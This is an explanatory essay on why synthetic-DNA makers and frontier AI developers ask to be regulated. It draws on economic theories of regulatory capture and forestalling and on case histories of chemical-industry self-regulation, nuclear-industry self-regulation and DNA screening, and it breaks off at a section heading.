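# Why AI developers and synthetic-DNA companies ask to be regulated, and what their critics say

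## Why a company might ask for rules on itself

Most companies usually ask governments for less regulation, but some ask for more regulation of their own industry, sometimes in words they drafted themselves. In 2026, the companies that make DNA to order for laboratories and the developers of the most capable AI models pushed unusually hard for such rules. Most of the reasons they might have, and most of those their critics suspect, are older than either industry. Economists worked out several of them between 1971 and 2000, using truckers, oil refiners and chemical plants as examples.

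Twist Bioscience makes DNA molecules from sequences that its customers send in. Biologists buy such DNA for ordinary research, but a buyer could also order parts of a dangerous virus, so Twist checks the order and the customer before it ships. This is called DNA synthesis screening, and no general US law requires it. An executive-branch policy covers federally funded research, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* leaves the remaining gap to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites tests in which several US companies were willing to ship fragments of viruses on the government's list of dangerous agents to home addresses without asking about the buyer. The group also quotes Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, who says that most DNA makers behave well but that "there are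 some companies that are not good actors." Twist already screened its orders at its own expense. In June 2026, executives of Twist and another DNA maker, Ansa Biotechnologies, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, Quartz (2026) reported.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for regulation that would change its own work more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that developers needed to slow down until safeguards caught up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective way to do this was to regulate every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) in the United States, requiring transparency, outside audits and evaluators stationed permanently inside the companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) noted that Anthropic's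 competitor OpenAI was by then backing a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

### The legal terms

Most economists use "regulation" to mean restraints that a government imposes on firms, according to *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998). Self-regulation means that firms restrain themselves, alone or through an industry body. For example, professions license their members, and film studios rate their films. The loosest form is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Not every industry is free to regulate itself; drug companies, for example, may not approve their own drugs (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

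Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts enforce it after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying is one reason companies spend on safety beforehand. A liability shield is a law that blocks or limits lawsuits for a defined kind of harm. One example would be a law barring all suits against DNA makers over the misuse of their products. A safe harbor gives similar protection only to companies that meet certain conditions, such as DNA makers whose screening has passed an inspection.

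Preemption happens when a federal law displaces state law. Suppose one state requires AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year, another requires no audit, and Congress then requires one every two years. Under floor preemption, the federal law displaces only weaker state rules, so the yearly audit requirement survives. Ceiling preemption displaces stricter rules as well, including the yearly audit. Economists also use "preempt" to mean heading off a law that does not exist yet, which is more clearly called forestalling.

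### Regulation that an industry acquires

Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its largest members, instead of the public. The idea is usually traced to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in his famous article. Stigler (1971) wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which also designs it for its own benefit. Because the state can coerce and companies can't, an industry may want the state to give it money, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes for its products (such as margarine for butter) or keep prices up. Stigler thought that control over entry was usually worth more than cash. He argued that American oil refiners preferred import quotas to subsidies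 because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer to refining.

Stigler's example was the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every state had one, and the railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had influenced some of them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler compared the states and found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. The last finding supports his thesis a little less well, because heavy trucks damage poor roads, and a legislature that cared only about the public would also have set lower limits where roads were poor.

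Stigler admitted exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and he saw that large firms do not get everything they want from politics. The oil quotas, for example, gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Still, a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a more careful argument by the economist Sam Peltzman, that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor big firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective, for instance, costs a great deal, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small innovator. This milder claim is more useful for DNA and AI because it allows that a rule can protect both the public and incumbents.

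Bruce Yandle came to a similar view from inside the government. He joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and occasionally feared that he would get rid of them. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut competitors for a day. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people, but a company that sincerely fears a danger and also stands to profit from the rule against it is both, which makes its motive much harder to judge.

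### Six motives and what each would lead one to expect

A company's public statements rarely show why it asks for regulation, since it would give the same reason for almost any of the motives below. Its conduct is better evidence, because different motives should lead to different conduct.

A company may simply be worried about a danger that it can't remove alone. If a DNA maker turns away a suspicious customer, that person can order elsewhere, and if an AI developer delays a model, its competitors can still release theirs. A company with this motive should want the rule to apply to itself as strictly as to anyone else. It should keep supporting the rule when amendments make compliance more expensive, and it should already be taking any precautions that work even if other companies don't take them.

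A related motive is the wish for a level playing field. Screening takes time and money, and Gronvall (2022), in *Hearing to Discuss AB1963 "Gene Synthesis Providers"*, told California legislators that companies which screened voluntarily were at a competitive disadvantage. People often express the two motives together. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* asks for a level playing field and also warns against relying on every company to choose safety over revenue. But the two motives lead to different views of what the rule should contain. A company that mainly wants its competitors to pay what it pays will ask for a standard close to its current practice, with real enforcement against those who fall short, and will be lukewarm about any duty that goes further.

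Raising rivals' costs is the less innocent relative. The company supports a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising costs needs no such sacrifice, and it pays even if every competitor survives, because competitors with higher costs produce less and the price rises. A mandatory product standard, they noted, might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Their condition for a profitable strategy is that, with the large firm's output held constant, the price must rise by more than the large firm's own average cost. In symbols,

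price rise = ΔMC ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), s is the large firm's market share, e measures how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise, and f how strongly the small firms expand. With a market share of one half, e = 1 and f = 2, the price rises by half of ΔMC. If a rule then adds $4 per unit to the small firms' costs and $1 to the large firm's, the price goes up by $2 and the large firm earns an extra $1 on each unit.

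Compliance can take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. A compliance department that costs $2 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales and 20% of the revenue of one with $10 million. In reply to the worry about capture, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who favor mandatory DNA screening, argue in *Competitive Compliance* that free, open-source screening tools have made compliance much cheaper. That is a good answer about software costs, but someone still has to investigate the customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the sources of the policy's momentum but also lists capture as a risk. Critics make the accusation more forcefully about AI. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's post on the blog AI Central, argues that the developers' safety campaign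 would impose costs that only incumbents can absorb. It reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has called the campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. If that were the aim, the large developers would probably resist exemptions for small ones, because a law that covers only the largest developers would do little to keep smaller competitors out.

Forestalling means adopting a mild measure to make a stricter law less likely. In a hypothetical case, a strict law would cost a company $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $50 million. A voluntary pledge would cost $10 million and reassure legislators enough to cut that chance to 20%, lowering the law's expected cost to $20 million. After its own cost, the pledge would leave the company $20 million better off on average, whether or not it made anyone safer.

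The pledge can leave the public better or worse off. Suppose the strict law would prevent $400 million of harm and would replace the pledge if it passed. Without the pledge, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected benefit is $200 million. With the pledge, that chance falls to 20% and its expected benefit to $80 million. The pledge would remain in force in the other 80% of cases, so it would have to prevent more than $150 million of harm for the public to gain.

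Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), the published version of the self-regulation paper, sets out the formal theory. In its model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to pay to organize and lobby for a stricter rule. Then the firms produce and sell. Firms that want to forestall a rule cut just enough pollution to make lobbying not worth the expense. They need not cut any if organizing is very expensive for consumers. They may also do nothing if it is very cheap, since a rule is coming anyway. Surprisingly, under certain conditions, consumers who accept the voluntary cut end up better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had lobbied for a rule. Consumers could still lobby after the cut, with pollution already lower, so if they choose not to, they must prefer the voluntary cut alone.

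Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because the firm has built it into its machinery. Their reassuring result depends heavily on this assumption, so it does not extend to a written pledge that a company can revise next year.

Their evidence, in the 1998 working version, concerns seventeen toxic chemicals whose release no US rule limited at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The pattern fits the theory, although such groups can also shame companies or sway their customers when no law is likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests more directly whether pledges reduce demand for laws, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programs made all three groups less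 inclined to seek strict rules, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. The tactic also carries a risk for the company. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) shows that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from the firms that had shown they could do more. A company trying to forestall a law should therefore make its pledges when a law is near, prefer that the whole industry make them together, and let them lapse when the threat recedes. It may well praise regulation in general while lobbying against the strict bill under consideration.

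A company may also support a rule because it comes with legal protection, such as a liability shield, a safe harbor, or preemption of state laws. The test is whether the company still supports the rule after legislators remove that protection. A company may want preemption because complying with one national rule costs less than complying with fifty state rules, even when the national rule is just as strict. Only a comparison of the federal rule with the state laws it would displace can show whether the company would also have fewer duties.

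Finally, companies may want to be trusted. Customers, staff and investors all react to signs of danger. When the US government first published data on toxic releases, the stock value of the reporting firms fell by $4.1 million that day, according to a study by Hamilton that Maxwell and colleagues cite. The firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Staff can exert just as much pressure. According to Nautilus, the public alarm about AI in September 2026 began with a researcher who left Anthropic to voice his fears. A company that wants trust will choose measures that outsiders can see, and it may do so even when no legislation is expected. It has less reason to want a law, because a law improves every competitor's reputation just as much. The exception is an industry in which one careless firm can frighten customers away from all the firms.

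### What critics mean by safety theater

Critics who doubt these measures often call them safety theater. The phrase adapts "security theater", which Barry Popik's *Security Theater* traces to *Beyond Fear*, a 2003 book by the security specialist Bruce Schneier. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) defines security theater as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. He gives the example of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

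Schneier had earlier been kinder to security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes the electronic ankle bracelets that a hospital put on newborn babies to prevent abduction. The United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years. The bracelets mostly reassured mothers, whose fear exceeded the danger, and Schneier thought that was worth a small sum. They also protected the hospital from lawsuits, because a jury looking at a weeping mother would not care much about abduction statistics. A company can therefore benefit in court from a safety measure that prevents very little.

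When people apply the phrase to AI and DNA companies, they may be making any of three charges, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the measure does nothing. A tester can settle that by ordering a dangerous sequence under a false name and seeing whether it arrives. The second is that the company would have done the same thing anyway. AI Central says this of the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, claiming that every signatory already had the controls it calls for. The critic here accepts that the measure may work but denies that the announcement added anything, and the evidence lies in the company's practice before and after. The third and most serious charge is that the measure displaces something stronger. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Nautilus quotes, read the accord as amounting to "We agree not to be regulated."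 Proving this charge takes a plausible account of the law that would otherwise have passed, which is always partly guesswork. Even a new and effective measure can leave the public worse off in this way, as the pledge in the invented example does if it prevents less than $150 million of harm.

### Motive and merit

A self-interested motive does not make a rule bad. Sunday closing laws gave Baptists the quiet Sundays they wanted, even though bootleggers profited too. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis in which DNA screening returns about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate may be too high, but its accuracy depends on pathogens and prices, not on why Twist wants the law. A sincerely frightened company can still ask for a useless law.

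Motive still matters in practice. It suggests which clauses deserve suspicion, and it helps to predict what a company will do once legislators start to amend the text. Four questions get at this without requiring anyone to see into an executive's mind, and they apply equally to a trade code, a pledge and a statute:

1. Who drafted the rule? A company that writes the first text chooses the definitions and thresholds, and later drafters tend to start from them.
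2. What did the company gain? The answer may be a liability shield, relief from state laws, a burden on competitors or simply a better reputation.
3. What did it give up? Money counts, and so do delayed products and the freedom to change its mind. A duty to go on doing what it already did costs it mainly that freedom.
4. Who could enforce the rule, and with what penalty?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates security agreements with private companies, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former member of the committee's staff applied that standard to the White House accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, and objected to the accord's wording. In it, the companies declare that they "believe" each of them "should" put controls in place. The writer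 says a government lawyer would strike both words because no one could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

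## Chemical and nuclear companies that wrote their own safety rules

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

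The industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, wrote its own version, which members ratified in October 1989 and had to adopt to stay in the association. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on subjects from process safety to emergency planning with neighbors. Part of its purpose was to forestall stricter laws. The researcher Givel, who used confidential papers from the association, went further and called the program a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

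The members promised to do certain things but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year in a report that its chief executive signed and no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

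Members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. Campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group tested this promise in 1992 by phoning 192 of the members' plants and asking nine questions about the policies. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

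### Pollution among members and non-members

King and Lenox asked whether members nevertheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

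King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how harmful each one is, based on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so they counted a pound of arsenic as equal to 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

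The companies that joined tended to be bigger and better known, and were dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry as a whole improved faster after the code began, but members improved no faster than they had before.

This comparison is weak because companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis (a fixed-effects model) that compares each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis can estimate the code's effect only from companies that joined or left, and few did. King and Lenox concluded, fairly,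 that they had much better grounds for saying the code didn't help than for saying it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies chose whether to join, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are facts that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code costs Dow less, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect the air in Louisiana, so any change there can be attributed to membership. The method fails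 if Dow, having learned to cut emissions in New Jersey, installs the same equipment in Louisiana, and they had to assume that this did not happen much. They also used other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The exact figure deserves some caution, because in the earlier version, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the main estimate was not statistically significant and the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Neither version shows any sign of a substantial benefit.

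King and Lenox suggest that a safety code could make pollution worse because membership made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders, so a dirty company felt less pressure once it had joined. Membership could also offer some protection in court, where a company could cite it to argue that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent.

### Accidents

The same two economists found a more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or sent at least three to the hospital.

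In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, according to the slides that accompany *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The study's favorable result depends on correcting for which firms joined. The instrument this time was the share of a firm's emissions that federal law already required it to control. A firm with a high share had to spend the money anyway, so it might as well join and get the publicity. The legal requirement should not affect accidents directly, because the equipment firms had to install treats waste gases before they leave the plant and does not stop workers from falling or tanks from exploding.

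The size of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that without the code members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the non-members' actual rate. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran compared members with non-members that resembled them in measurable ways, the benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a cut of a little under 30%. That is the safer figure, although this method cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Even so, they put the savings at $180 million a year.

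If both sets of findings are right, the code made plants safer for their workers but exposed their neighbors to more pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation. An accident is expensive for the company, which loses equipment and pays more for insurance. Much of the prevention is cheap because it only takes attention from managers. The code required self-audits and a chief executive's signature, and executives had to discuss their record with their peers. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, and the company gains little from it if the law does not limit the chemical in question. On this account, the code could only help companies do what was already in their financial interest.

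The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They think either the early members had made the easy gains or the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification changed

The association gradually added checks. In 1996 it offered a voluntary review by industry peers, which did not check a plant's emissions or whether it obeyed the law. In 2002 it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to get certified. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The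 code no longer distinguished members from other companies. The industry also used the reform to answer its critics. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research on members' pollution, an industry spokesman replied that a modernized system had already replaced the old codes.

King and Lenox had named the lack of outside checks as a likely reason for the code's failure on pollution, as had Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, so certification was a good test of that explanation. The finished version of the study by Vidovic and her coauthors, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no discernible effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification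 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

The content of the audits probably explains much of this. Auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting goals and checking its progress. The company chose the goals, and no certificate depended on reaching a given level of emissions, so an independent auditor could truthfully pass a company that polluted as much as before.

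### Nuclear inspectors from rival plants

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated called for stricter government standards and told the American nuclear industry to set and police its own as well. That December, the power companies founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

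INPO sends teams into every plant about every two years. In 2010, a team had about twenty people, most of them on loan from other power companies, and spent two weeks on site watching operators work and testing them in simulators. INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. The grades were not made public, but once a year INPO's president showed them all to the chief executives of the country's 26 nuclear power companies in a private meeting, where any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it.

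Power companies faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as shame. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the companies own, charged lower premiums for plants with better grades and would probably have dropped a company that left INPO, though none had left. INPO could also tell the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about a plant that would not improve.

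INPO's best-known test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner did too little about them. The plant kept running for more than two years, until the regulator ordered it to shut down in March 1987. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Although it took a government order to stop the plant, people in the industry remember the episode as proof of INPO's power.

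Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive in 2010, told a federal commission that reactors had gone from producing 63% of their maximum power in the 1980s to 91% (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Automatic shutdowns had fallen from seven a year at each reactor to none at the average one, and workers' exposure to radiation had dropped by a factor of six. These gains are real, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed to them, because every plant was a member, which left no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules over the same years. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the fullest independent account, draws on more than a hundred interviews and credits INPO with a major part in the transformation. The book is good evidence of how the pressure worked but weaker evidence of how much it achieved.

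*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at one or more of at least 62 nuclear plants, some of them years after the regulator had declared the issue resolved. The report criticized the regulator, but INPO had by then been inspecting the same plants for over a decade.

### The Price-Anderson Act

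A federal law also limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident, a protection the chemical companies lacked. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when it wanted private companies to build reactors but insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The act committed $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance and barred claims above the total of $560 million.

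Congress later shifted the government's share to the industry. There are now two layers:

1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of liability insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, all operators contribute, whoever had the accident. Each owes up to about $158 million for every large reactor it runs, plus a possible surcharge of 5%, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year.

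With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is

$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

That sum is also the cap on liability. If damages exceed it, the act commits Congress only to considering what further compensation is needed. In return for the cap, operators give up their main legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. Congress last renewed the act in 2024, extending it by forty years to the end of 2065.

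Supporters say the industry could not have existed without the cap. Manufacturers told Congress in the 1950s that they would leave the field if their liability stayed unlimited. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld the act in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, after a lower court found that two plants in the Carolinas would probably not be completed without it. Much of the evidence came from companies that stood to benefit, but the claim is believable for 1957, when insurers had no accident records on which to base a price. It is harder to judge today because no American company has ever had to run a commercial reactor without the cap.

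Opponents call the cap a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear any damage above it. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit. Such accidents are rare, though, so the subsidy's average value may be small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it came to less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. A subsidy that small would weaken the opponents' case, but it would also make it less clear why the industry needs the cap. The likely reason is that investors fear ruin more than the average loss, and no insurer sells unlimited cover.

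An example illustrates the objection that the cap weakens care. Suppose a repair would reduce the chance of an accident causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders by one in a thousand. The repair is worth $50 million to the public, but it saves the industry as a whole at most $16.3 million in expected payments. An operator with one reactor saves about $166,000 in expected contributions, no more than other operators save per reactor. The operator would also lose its own plant in the accident. If the plant is worth $5 billion, the repair is worth another $5 million to the operator. That is by far the larger part of its incentive, but the total is still well short of $50 million.

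The shared layer of insurance does, however, give every operator a financial reason to care how the others behave. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that INPO was created because the companies realized after Three Mile Island that they were each other's insurers. The timing fits, but in 1979 each company's contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor, much less than it would lose if a frightened public or the regulator closed its plants. The shared insurance probably matters more now than it did when INPO was founded. The proposals to limit AI developers' liability raise the same question of what a company should have to do in return.

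### The conditions for success

Andrew King, who co-wrote the first pollution study, later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs need an outside threat and impartial checks on compliance. INPO had the regulator's backing and inspectors who could recognize a badly run control room. Responsible Care had neither at first. It later hired impartial auditors, but they did not judge results.

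The number of companies also mattered. In 2010 the nuclear power industry had 26 companies at 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, so the chief executives could all meet in one room. The chemical association had about 180 members, and well over a thousand chemical firms were outside it. Those firms could sell chemicals without joining, whereas a power company that left INPO would have had great trouble insuring its reactors. King and Lenox also note that government regulation limited competition among nuclear companies. A company could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without strengthening a rival.

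The two bodies also had different loyalties. Ellis said that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. The chemical association was founded in the nineteenth century to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it still lobbied for them while it ran Responsible Care. A trade body that lobbies for its members can serve them by improving the industry's image, even if safety at their plants does not improve.

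After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, modeled on INPO. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, was too compromised to be a reliable source of standards, Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported. In 2011 the oil companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

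## The DNA makers' voluntary screening code

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website, pay by credit card and receive the DNA by express mail. The supplier joins nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, in the order the customer specified, checks the result and inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy. According to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, about 50 companies sold gene-length DNA by 2010, most of them in the United States, Germany and China. Customers use the DNA to study cells and develop vaccines and drugs.

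The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material, and one of them told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning about terrorists. Other scientists recreated the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. But the danger is easy to overstate, because getting the DNA, the step that screening guards, is only one of several. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper by a consortium of engineering biologists, notes that a piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, and an attacker would still have to produce the organism in quantity and spread it.

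### How a company screens an order

Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genomes and flags a close match to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The company also confirms the customer's identity and employer and searches government lists of people and organizations barred from such purchases. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (Williams and Kane, 2023) lists other warning signs from federal guidance, such as a customer who has no clear need for the DNA or who offers to pay far too much for it.

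Most flagged orders are innocent, partly because harmless and harmful microbes share many genes. An expert at the company therefore looks at what the sequence does and asks what the customer wants it for. In July 2009, Blue Heron Biotechnology, one of the first American companies to screen, received an order from a Japanese government laboratory for part of the genome of a newly discovered hemorrhagic fever virus. Its reviewers decided that the order was legitimate, presumably for a vaccine, and the company filled it. If an order still looks suspicious after review, a company should refuse it and tell the FBI or another police force. The company also keeps a record of the order, the customer and the checks. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry body, keep these records for at least eight years, because prosecutors have that long to bring an indictment.

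Screening now takes a larger share of a supplier's costs because DNA has become much cheaper, while following up on flagged orders still takes skilled people's time. If the checks cost $10 an order, they add 2% to a $500 order but 10% to a $100 order. As prices fall, suppliers that screen are therefore at a greater disadvantage to those that don't, which gave DNA makers a commercial reason to care how strict any common rule would be.

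### The 2006 dispute over self-governance

The first proposals came from scientists. In 2004 George Church, a synthetic biologist at Harvard, suggested that companies screen every order, that governments license the machines and chemicals for making DNA, and that a central clearinghouse investigate suspicious orders. That December, Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably included the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), DNA makers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious felony, which gave them a legal reason as well as a public-spirited one to know what they were making.

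In May 2006 synthetic biologists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how the field might govern itself. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, had drafted a proposal. On the eve of the meeting, 35 groups, including Greenpeace International and GeneWatch, published an open letter urging the scientists to abandon it and submit to public debate and government regulation instead. An account on the Lifeboat Foundation's website says the groups also thought the draft neglected environmental and other risks. The industry codes that followed covered the misuse of orders but not the possible effects of an engineered organism escaping, so they did not address that complaint.

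Some attendees wanted to recommend that companies screen orders and report suspicious ones, but the group never formally voted on the proposal. A month later, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think the companies probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could discredit all of them. Chemical companies were in much the same position after Bhopal.

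That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to make their screening more consistent. They also planned to lobby for sensible regulation and against laws like the smallpox statute, and wanted robust rules in place before anything went wrong. They set up a way to report suspicious orders with the FBI's help, but the consortium ran on volunteer labor and gradually became inactive.

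That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, made the strongest official call for regulation. It recommended that the government set common screening standards, require companies to follow them and make federal research money conditional on using compliant suppliers. An interagency group that began work in June 2007 chose voluntary guidelines instead. Its members feared that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and thought guidelines would be easier to update as the science changed.

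### Two codes in one month

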